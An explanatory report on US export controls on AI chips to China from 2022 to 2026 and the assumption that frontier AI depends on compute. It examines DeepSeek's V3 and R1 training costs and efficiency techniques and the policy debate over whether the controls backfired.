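# Chip export controls and the assumption that frontier AI depends on compute

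## What do the US chip controls restrict, and why does the case for them rest on compute?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Exporters need a licence, and for most of that time officials have reviewed applications with a presumption of refusal. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the rules, which also cover many chips that foreign companies make with American technology.

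The case for the controls rests on the view that progress in AI depends on compute, the quantity of calculation that goes into developing or running an AI system and, by extension, the chips that supply it. If compute remains the scarce input to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given date, whoever controls the supply of chips can influence who develops those models. But if better methods or copied outputs can replace chips, the controls deprive American firms of a large market and achieve little. The argument became public in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it had apparently trained on a modest budget, and nearly two years of further evidence has accumulated since.

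### Training, inference and the chips that do both

The controls concern AI accelerators, which are data-centre chips for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most are graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPUs suit AI because the work consists mainly of multiplying grids of numbers, and a GPU can do many of these multiplications at once. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits specifically for this. The first version could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third in one tick of the chip's clock, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps. The H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip that became the industry's standard point of comparison, performs roughly a thousand trillion 16-bit operations a second.

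Accelerators are used for training, which produces a model, and inference, which runs the finished model to get answers. The model is a neural network, a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the network predicts the next piece of a text, and a program measures the error and slightly adjusts the parameters. This repeats across trillions of pieces. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and the program adjusts the parameters according to how the attempts score.

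Engineers estimate the bill for pretraining with a rule of thumb. It takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word), so

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the training compute in FLOP, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind described in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which works out at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. One H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would need some 47 years for that. A thousand of them would need 17 days.

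Inference takes only about two operations per parameter for each token. At peak speed, one H100 could do the arithmetic for a thousand-token answer from the same model in well under a second, although in practice fetching the parameters from memory takes longer. But every answer requires more computation, so a developer needs a big cluster for weeks to train a model, and then enough chips, wherever they are, to keep up with its users. A government that wants to hinder a rival's training run has to keep large clusters out of the rival's hands, while hindering the service means limiting the rival's total stock of chips.

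### How chips came to look like the input to control

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026), both at Berkeley, trace the idea that frontier AI depends on compute through a series of research papers. They think policymakers drew the wrong lesson from those papers. Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, found that a model's error falls along a smooth curve as the model and its training data grow. OpenAI extended the finding to the design behind today's language models and showed that error also falls smoothly as compute grows. These patterns are called scaling laws. The Chinchilla work then showed how to split a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more training text.

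In OpenAI's 2020 version, the error in predicting text falls roughly as C raised to the power −0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about 11 per cent. This regularity supports the case for chip controls, because a laboratory that can buy more compute can count on a better model, and few other inputs have such predictable returns. The small size of the gains weakens the case, because a developer with a tenth of the compute gets a somewhat worse model that may still be perfectly usable. It is hard to tell how much worse from the curve alone, because a small drop in prediction error can determine whether the computer code a model writes will run. Researchers also reported "emergent abilities", skills that small models lacked and large ones had. As Gupta and Reddie note, that made it natural for officials to fear that a rival might cross some threshold of ability, and to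 focus on denying it the compute needed to do so.

Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that AI's demand for computing doubles every 6 to 10 months, while they find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled about every 17 months. Better chips alone can't meet that demand, so developers have had to buy many more of them. A company that wants to stay at the frontier needs new chips every year, and export controls can interrupt those deliveries.

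The policy scholar Ben Buchanan called compute, data and algorithms the "AI triad." Gupta and Reddie credit him with the argument that compute gives the United States the most durable advantage of the three, since only a few places make advanced chips and a government can license their export. Inspectors can count chips, whereas algorithms cross borders in published papers or with engineers who leave, and data is easy to copy. Nvidia designs most of the best accelerators, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes them, and one Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print their finest patterns. A stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers is a chokepoint, because a government with influence over those suppliers can cut others off.

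In the 1990s, the US classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway, through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had dismantled most of the restrictions (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Chips seem harder to copy. *Sovereign by necessity?*, the same paper, also reports that the US and China together control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, though people sometimes read this figure as a measure of American leverage alone.

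Electricity, like chips, is a physical limit on compute. *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers*, from the Washington think tank IFP, describes frontier research as increasingly limited by compute, and compute as increasingly limited by access to electricity. A US power shortage would shrink an American lead in chips even if China could buy no more than it can now.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

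BIS announced the first controls on 7 October 2022, some weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the main licence requirements, which cover high-performance chips and computers that contain them, anything destined for a Chinese supercomputer, and equipment bound for China's advanced chip factories. Americans also needed a licence to help those factories. The measures took effect in three steps over two weeks. The legal text, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), gives mostly military reasons: the design of nuclear, hypersonic and other weapons, faster battlefield decisions, and surveillance of citizens. It mentions AI as one of several uses of fast computers.

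A year later, on 17 October 2023, BIS updated the first package with *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), which covered the slightly slowed chips that Nvidia had been selling to China in the meantime. The official reason was still China's military modernisation, but the emphasis had moved towards AI. *Department of Commerce Issues New Export Controls on Semiconductors* (2023), by the law firm Akin, described the target as chips good at training large AI systems, and the purpose as largely to inhibit frontier models in China. From 17 November 2023, the licence requirement also applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an accelerator and feeds it data, along with more kinds of chipmaking equipment.

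The most ambitious rule never took practical effect. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system. Woodward and Rogoyski describe three tiers: eighteen close allies with preferential access, arms-embargoed countries with almost none, and caps on computing power for everyone else. For the first time, the government also controlled model weights, the trained parameters themselves, for unpublished models that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, about 170 times as many as Chinchilla. The rule was explicitly based on the premise that frontier AI depends on compute. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a law firm's summary, refers to the large chip clusters "necessary to train" the most advanced models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule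 on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that on 13 May 2025 BIS, under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

Policy on direct sales to China then changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the 2023 limits. It reversed that decision in July, and in August it agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the government. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the government collects its share as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States.

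BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that into law on 15 January 2026. BIS now reviews licence applications for the H200 and its equivalents case by case instead of presuming denial. The exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their chips, an independent American laboratory must test each shipment, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. That is a large concession, although the H200-class chips counted as uncontrolled still need a licence.

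The unenforced diffusion rule had left it unclear how the controls applied to Chinese companies outside China. Quartz (2026) reported on whether their subsidiaries in places like Malaysia had obtained Nvidia's top processors without the required licences. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the 2023 licence requirement had applied to them all along. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains the guidance in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

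A Chinese company barred from buying a chip could still rent time on one in a data centre abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that the hardware stays where it is and the customer in China uses it over the network. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, made its money by renting out capacity in Southeast Asia to Chinese technology companies in this way.

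The rule of 16 November 2026 goes after that business. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) (the text calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order) contains four changes that matter here:

- Exporters need a licence for chips that they know will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.
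- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence because of the risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if exporters meet reporting requirements.
- Data centres that already supply Chinese companies on that scale have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.
- The diffusion rule formally disappears.

Online shops and social media companies may continue renting chips for their recommendation systems. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" in the regulators' unit of chip performance. It equals about 760 H100s, added up across linked data centres, which is tiny compared with the clusters that train frontier models. The rule took effect on 19 November, so the 90 days end in mid-February 2027 and nobody yet knows how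 much rented compute it will remove. Enforcement may depend on who is in charge. BIS (2026) stated in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as proof that the Commerce Department had resisted it to the end. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached data centres serving Chinese AI companies while the department left the old rule unresolved.

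A day after BIS filed the rule, Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report, puts the quarter's sales of those chips at $2.4 billion, and the company's forecast includes none. Washington had not withdrawn its approval, so the halt depends on Nvidia, whose board could resume sales under the January policy.

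### What the controls are for, and what they assume

Officials have defended the controls with reasons that support different policies. One aim is to keep a lead at the frontier. Three weeks before the first rules, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, argued that the US should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips, where it had previously aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Officials also cited American technological superiority to justify the January 2026 H200 rule, although it allows the sale of better chips to China than before.

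The controls also aim to limit how widely a rival can deploy AI. Morrison Foerster describes the whole effort since 2022 as a way to restrict the compute China needs to "develop and deploy" frontier models, and BIS's November text refers to running models as well as training them. A country with an excellent model but few chips can serve few users and run few copies of the model to do work or hacking. The cap on H200 sales makes some sense given this aim, because it limits how many chips are sold.

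The remaining aim is to deny particular dangerous capabilities. BIS named weapons design and surveillance in 2022, and added cyber-espionage, disruption of networks and disinformation in 2026. A relative lead does little to serve this aim, because a model that can help somebody build a weapon can do so even if an American model is better, and an H200 can run it.

Gupta and Reddie criticize this last aim. They argue that officials never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, so compute became the goal because it could be counted. They point out that Ukraine's army uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on small computers roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. They also cite a Chinese-origin dataset for training software to pick out radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers. No chip control will stop work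 like this. But these examples are much weaker evidence about general-purpose models, where Woodward and Rogoyski see the fastest growth in tests of offensive hacking.

Each aim leans on the compute assumption, but on different parts of it. Taken apart, the assumption contains four claims.

1. The frontier needs large compute. Nobody matches the best models of the day on a small budget.
2. Nothing else substitutes for it. Better algorithms, a rival's outputs as training material, or more engineers cannot make up for a large shortage of chips.
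3. The restricted chips are the ones that matter. Developers cannot get the same work out of chips that fall below the limits, or out of Chinese ones.
4. A given capability stays expensive long enough for delay to be useful. If the cost of reaching it collapses within months, the controls buy only those months, and somebody has to have a use for them.

These can fail separately. If the frontier takes more compute every year but a model as good as last year's best can run on a modest server, the United States would keep its lead, but the attempt to deny dangerous capabilities would fail. If Chinese developers find a way to train models as good as any in the world with little compute, the lead would be gone, but serving those models to a billion people would still take a great many chips.

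## What did DeepSeek show in the winter of 2024 to 2025?

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. By Monday 27 January DeepSeek's app topped Apple's American download chart, and that day many investors concluded that the company had learned to build frontier AI with very few chips. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its market value in one day, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. TechSpot called the loss a record, though the shares later recovered most of it.

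Most headlines about DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 cited a training cost of under $6 million. That figure had been published a month earlier for DeepSeek's V3 model.

### What the $5.6 million covers

That model was V3, a general chat model that DeepSeek released in December 2024. R1 is the same model with further training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) measures the training in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed to fit the 2022 rules. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days on that cluster. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000, and the final training stages took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour and got $5.576 million.

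The famous figure is therefore what it would have cost to rent the chips for one successful run. A rental price covers the chips' wear and electricity for those hours, but not the researchers' pay or the purchase of chips that a company needs all year round. DeepSeek also said the figure excluded its earlier research and its trials of designs, algorithms and data, which would include any failed attempts before the official run.

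In one of those trials, DeepSeek tested 8-bit arithmetic on a model about the size of V2, V3's predecessor, over roughly a trillion tokens and compared the result with a 16-bit version. V2 needs about 155 billion operations per token, according to DeepSeek, so training both versions would have taken about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 8 per cent of the compute used for V3's pretraining. V3's final training stages also used outputs from an early model of the R1 series, and the 5,000 GPU-hours counted for those stages are probably too few to include developing that model.

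DeepSeek did not disclose R1's own cost until September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the reinforcement learning worked. At each step, the model attempted 32 questions, 16 times each. The questions came from fields like mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The training software then adjusted the model's parameters to make attempts that scored above the average for their question more likely, and the others less likely. The model saw no worked solutions. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

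This produced R1-Zero, which reasoned well but wrote text that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3's base model, trained it on some readable examples and ran more reinforcement learning. R1-Zero took 101,000 H800-hours, creating the training examples took 5,000 and R1 took 41,000. The total was 147,000 hours, or $294,000 at the same rate of $2 an hour.

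Some newspapers wrongly reported this as the cost of R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that the sum excludes the roughly $6 million for the base model, V3. It also excludes preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips. Still, it is lower than outsiders had expected. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, had guessed about $1 million soon after the release.

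### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis. Its report *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. These included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. CSIS, citing the same estimate, also lists 30,000 H20s, a weaker chip that was still legal to sell in China at the time, in addition to 10,000 A100s. SemiAnalysis put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the headline figure. DeepSeek shares the servers with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, and they are also used for trading and for running DeepSeek's models for users.

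SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources, and some parts of its estimate are much better supported than others. The A100s are well documented. High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of them by mid-2022, before the first controls, and DeepSeek has acknowledged owning some. The H800s are also fairly certain, because V3's design makes little sense on any other chip, as the next part explains. The H100s are disputed, since nobody could legally export them to China. CTV News carried a Reuters report that American officials believed DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of them after the controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

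DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) write in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that the network they built for V3 could connect 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited it to just over two thousand. This is hard to reconcile with the company having 20,000 H800s and H100s, unless most of them were at other sites or in use for other work. SemiAnalysis does say that the chips were spread across several locations. DeepSeek's total holdings could be well below 50,000 GPUs, and nobody outside the company can settle the figure. Even 10,000 would be several times the number it used for V3.

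### Where the savings came from

DeepSeek combined four main techniques. They save different things, and only one of them greatly reduces the number of operations in training.

V3 is a **mixture-of-experts** model. A dense model, the usual kind, uses every parameter for every token. In most layers of V3, most of the parameters are in 256 small sub-networks called experts. For each token, a small trained component called the router scores these experts, and the layer uses only the eight with the highest scores, plus one expert that processes every token. The model adds up their outputs and passes the result to the next layer. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any given token, so processing a token takes about as much compute as it would in a dense model an eighteenth of the size. The remaining parameters are still useful because other tokens use them.

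The scheme wastes hardware if the router keeps choosing the same few experts, because the chips that hold them are overloaded while the others sit idle. Earlier developers added a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which could make the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number, called a bias, to each expert's score and used the adjusted score only to choose experts. After every training step, the software lowered the bias for overused experts and raised it for underused ones.

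Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 took 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a large dense model from Meta. Training a model like Llama on V3's text at the same computing speed would have cost about $52 million.

DeepSeek's V3 reduced the memory that attention needs in long conversations. To generate each new token, a model uses all the earlier tokens in the conversation. The chip stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token, called keys and values, to avoid recomputing them every time. In a long conversation, these numbers fill the chip's memory, and the chip spends more time fetching them than calculating. V3 replaces them with one short compressed list per token. It needs 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up about 7 gigabytes with V3 and 52 with Llama.

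This technique did little to reduce the $5.6 million training cost, since pretraining doesn't use the store. It makes the finished model cheaper to run, and it helps in reinforcement learning, where the model writes millions of long answers. It also requires some extra arithmetic, which becomes noticeable once a conversation passes about 5,000 tokens.

**8-bit arithmetic.** DeepSeek did much of its training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, while most developers used 16-bit numbers. An H800 can in theory do twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers, which also take half the memory. But 8 bits can represent only 256 values, so one unusually large number in a grid forces the software to stretch the scale, and the small numbers round to zero. DeepSeek split the grids into small groups, such as 128 numbers in a row, and gave each group its own scale. It also found that the H800 kept only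 about 14 bits of precision when adding up long columns of 8-bit products, so it moved the running totals to more precise circuits at short intervals. It kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including the router, in higher precision. In tests, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit version's.

Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* notes that those exceptions make the real gain less than double. Patel and colleagues add that leading American laboratories had been training in 8 bits for some time but hadn't published it.

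**Communication tuned to the H800.** A mixture of experts requires heavy communication between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so nearly every token had to travel to other chips and back in nearly every layer. Epoch AI estimated that sending each token to its eight experts, once per layer, for the whole of the training text comes to about 10²⁰ bytes. Over the links between servers, at 50 gigabytes a second per chip, that takes 11 days. This counts only the outward trip in the first half of each training step. With the return trips and the second half included, communication alone could have taken longer than the whole run did.

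Nvidia had slowed the link between chips inside each server from 900 gigabytes a second on the H100 to 400 on the H800, but it was still about four times as fast as the connection between servers. DeepSeek therefore forced the router to pick experts in at most four servers per token. Each token crossed the slow network once per server, and the fast link distributed it from there. The engineers also rearranged the schedule so that the chips calculated on one batch while sending another, and they reserved some of each chip's processing units for moving data. These choices are among the better evidence that DeepSeek really used H800s, because much of this work would have been unnecessary on unrestricted chips.

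### Checking the arithmetic

The rule of thumb for training compute, six operations per parameter per token, needs one change for a mixture of experts. N is the number of parameters that work on each token, so

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is between five and six times the computation used to train Chinchilla, and about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶-operation threshold above which the AI diffusion rule, issued the same winter, would have controlled a model's weights.

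The 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining are 9.6 × 10⁹ GPU-seconds. Each chip therefore achieved

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.6 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

Epoch AI's estimates of laboratories' research spending put the H800's peak with 16-bit numbers at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The peak with 8-bit numbers is twice that. V3's training therefore ran at about 35 per cent of the 16-bit peak, or 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak. Epoch AI's early analysis of R1 arrived at 23 per cent because it assumed a slower version of the H800 than DeepSeek had. The rule of thumb ignores the operations that attention itself takes. DeepSeek's fuller count of 250 billion operations per token raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the shares to 39 and 20 per cent.

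Seventeen or 20 per cent is poor, and 35 to 39 per cent is decent for a model trained in 16 bits. The work on 8-bit numbers and communication therefore brought an awkward design up to roughly the speed that a well-run conventional one reaches on the same chips. The bill is low mainly because the mixture of experts needs few operations, although without the other work the chips would have been idle much of the time.

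Some commentators accused DeepSeek of making the numbers up. Anyone can download the model and count its parameters. Outsiders can't verify how much text DeepSeek trained it on, or for how long, but the reported figures are consistent with each other. Epoch AI found no sign of underreporting and thought the run looked, if anything, expensive for its size. According to CSIS, American researchers soon reproduced some of the results.

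### A break or a point on the trend?

A cheap model matters to the case for chip controls only if it also performs well. The scores below are percentages from Guo and colleagues, who used OpenAI's own scores for o1 because they had trouble getting access to it from China. The natural comparison for V3 is with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and for R1 it is with o1, the first well-known reasoning model.

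| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 16.0 | 9.3 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 65.0 | 49.9 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 50.8 | 38.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 28.4 | 38.2 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

V3 scores higher than GPT-4o on three of these tests and lower than Claude on three. R1 matches o1 in mathematics and software but scores well below it on facts. Developers choose which test results to publish, so the true gap was probably somewhat wider. OpenAI had also already shown results for o1's successor, o3, that were much better than R1's.

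Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the 4 × 10²⁵ it gives for OpenAI's o1. The o1 figure is an admitted guess, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used comparatively little compute for the further training. OpenAI has confirmed neither assumption.

The training costs can also be compared in dollars. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the week of the market fall, Dario Amodei disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, and was arguing for stricter controls, but he was also in a position to know. If the sum was $30 million, Sonnet cost about 5.4 times as much as V3. That gap is much smaller than the one in the popular story, in which DeepSeek did for $6 million what took American companies billions. The popular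 story compared the cost of a single training run with whole companies' spending.

Some fall in cost was expected anyway. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms and designs improve efficiency about threefold a year, and Amodei guessed that costs fall about fourfold a year overall. He also estimated that V3 was weaker than its American rivals by the equivalent of a factor of two in compute. Combining that gap with a full year of progress, he expected V3 to cost about one-eighth as much as those rivals, and he called it on-trend "at best."

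That is slightly unfair to DeepSeek. By Amodei's account, V3 matched American models that were 7 to 10 months older, and a trend of three- or fourfold a year yields a saving of two to three times over that period. His factor of two for quality raises the expected saving to four to six times, and the actual saving falls within that range. V3's scores against GPT-4o give some reason to drop that factor, and without it DeepSeek was ahead of the trend by about a factor of two, or six to seven months of ordinary progress. Only the tenfold gap to o1, the weakest of these figures, would suggest a bigger advance.

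V3 was on the trend, or perhaps a little above it. The surprise was that a Chinese company was the first to get there publicly. Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek's software was still about six months behind that of OpenAI and Anthropic in efficiency, which would mean that the American companies had equally good methods and kept them private. The episode came close to refuting the claim that nobody matches the best models of the day on a small budget, but did not. DeepSeek only came close to models from earlier in the year, and its cluster, though small by American standards, was far beyond the means of most companies.

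The difference in price made the cost gap between DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models look larger than it was. DeepSeek charged $2.20 for a million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount of o1's. Epoch AI attributed most of that difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

R1's low cost of $294,000 also depended on when it was trained. According to Amodei, reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 still produced huge gains, and several companies with a strong base model could reach about the same level. He expected this period to end quickly because the leading developers were already working to raise their spending on this stage to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond.

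## How did the dispute over DeepSeek and the controls divide?

By the end of January 2025, ten days after R1's release, American commentators were citing DeepSeek both as a reason to loosen the chip controls and as a reason to tighten them. Those who wanted to loosen them thought the controls had failed or had even helped China. Their opponents replied that DeepSeek's savings were ordinary, that the rules had only just started to work, or that the controls could only buy time. The same people often make several of these replies, but the replies rest on different premises, so evidence against one may not count against the others.

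### "The controls backfired"

*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that scarcity made Chinese companies more efficient. A company with almost unlimited computing power has little reason to use it carefully. The controls limited Chinese companies' computing power, so their engineers looked for and found ways to train good models on fewer chips. On this argument, China will eventually make leading chips of its own and will then have both the chips and the better methods.

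This view has some support. DeepSeek designed much of V3 around the H800's slow links. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that commercial companies have little motive to make their models very efficient, and that DeepSeek puts efficiency first partly because it lets a company short of compute build a larger model. The remarks leaked in July, and the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily published extracts in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026).

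But American laboratories pursue efficiency too, and as CSIS pointed out, DeepSeek's parent company was obsessed with efficiency before the controls existed. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) adds that if scarcity made for better research, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) makes the same point, arguing that nobody would advise Meta or OpenAI to give up nine-tenths of their computers. Scarcity clearly changes what engineers work on, but to show that it puts them ahead, Brookings would need evidence that DeepSeek did better than it would have with more chips, and V3 was roughly what the trend predicted.

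The other version of the backfire argument is about lost sales, and it is stronger. A chipmaker needs customers because they pay for the next design and write software for the current one. If Washington bans Nvidia from China, Huawei gets those customers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025 (AFP, *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*, 2025). He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent in about four years, and that the controls had energised local companies and brought them government support. By October he put the share at zero (Ma, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, 2025). In remarks published by Fierce Sensors, Huang also told investors that sheltering Chinese chipmakers from American competition would make them stronger abroad.

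Huang has an obvious interest here, since he valued the closed market at $50 billion. The fullest independent version of the argument is *Backfire* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank. *Backfire* estimates that American suppliers lost more than $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024, while Huawei raised its research spending and replaced thousands of foreign components. However, most of this concerns the sanctions that the US placed on Huawei in 2019, well before the AI chip rules, and those sanctions also hurt Huawei. Its share of world smartphone shipments fell from 20 per cent to almost nothing, and had recovered only to 4 per cent by the end of 2024. The report has less on AI chips, but it does say that the ban on Nvidia's H20 gave Huawei's Ascend 910C an almost immediate boost in China. It dates that ban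 to January 2025 instead of April.

ITIF's *Huawei Chairman Thanks US Sanctions for Fueling China's Chip Breakthroughs* (2026) notes that in June 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman publicly thanked the US for the sanctions. He probably would not have said the sanctions were working even if they were.

CSIS replies that Nvidia could sell every chip its manufacturer could make, so each chip sold to China would have left one fewer for another buyer, most likely an American company. This answers the argument that the controls harmed Nvidia fairly well. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was on course for record revenue of more than $370 billion, even though it was mostly locked out of China. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 chip companies in the US and allied countries, and found no substantial evidence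 of damage.

The argument that Nvidia can sell its chips to other customers doesn't address Huawei. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia still need chips, and may buy them from Huawei instead. The argument also fails for chips that Nvidia made specially for China, such as the H20. When the US began requiring licences for the H20, Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion write-down (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*).

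A better reply is that Beijing would have backed Huawei anyway. By ITIF's own account, Huawei had been preparing for American restrictions since 2012. Fortune reported that when Washington began to allow sales of older Nvidia chips again, Beijing resisted them to help local suppliers. The controls probably sped up a policy China already had, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

### "DeepSeek was on schedule"

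Amodei thought that V3 was an expected point on a falling cost curve. More importantly, he argued that better models are so valuable that companies will always put the savings into building them, and will in fact spend more than they had planned. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20 per cent of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. If somebody then finds a method that halves the compute needed, a developer can get the 40 per cent model for $5 million, or still spend $10 million and get a model that solves about 46 per cent.

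On this view, cheaper training makes chips more valuable, and the side with more chips gains the most from DeepSeek's published methods. The Foundation for American Innovation compared the efficiency gain to Henry Ford finding a way to drive ten times as far on the same fuel, which would have made oil reserves worth more. The spending plans of large chip buyers are consistent with this view. CSIS notes that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon responded to the DeepSeek shock by announcing plans to spend nearly 50 per cent more in 2025 than the previous year's record.

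Amodei went much further, predicting that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips, but China to get them only if the controls leaked badly, because smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but not $100 billion. If China couldn't get the chips, only the US and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while, and they might be able to keep their lead by using AI to build better AI.

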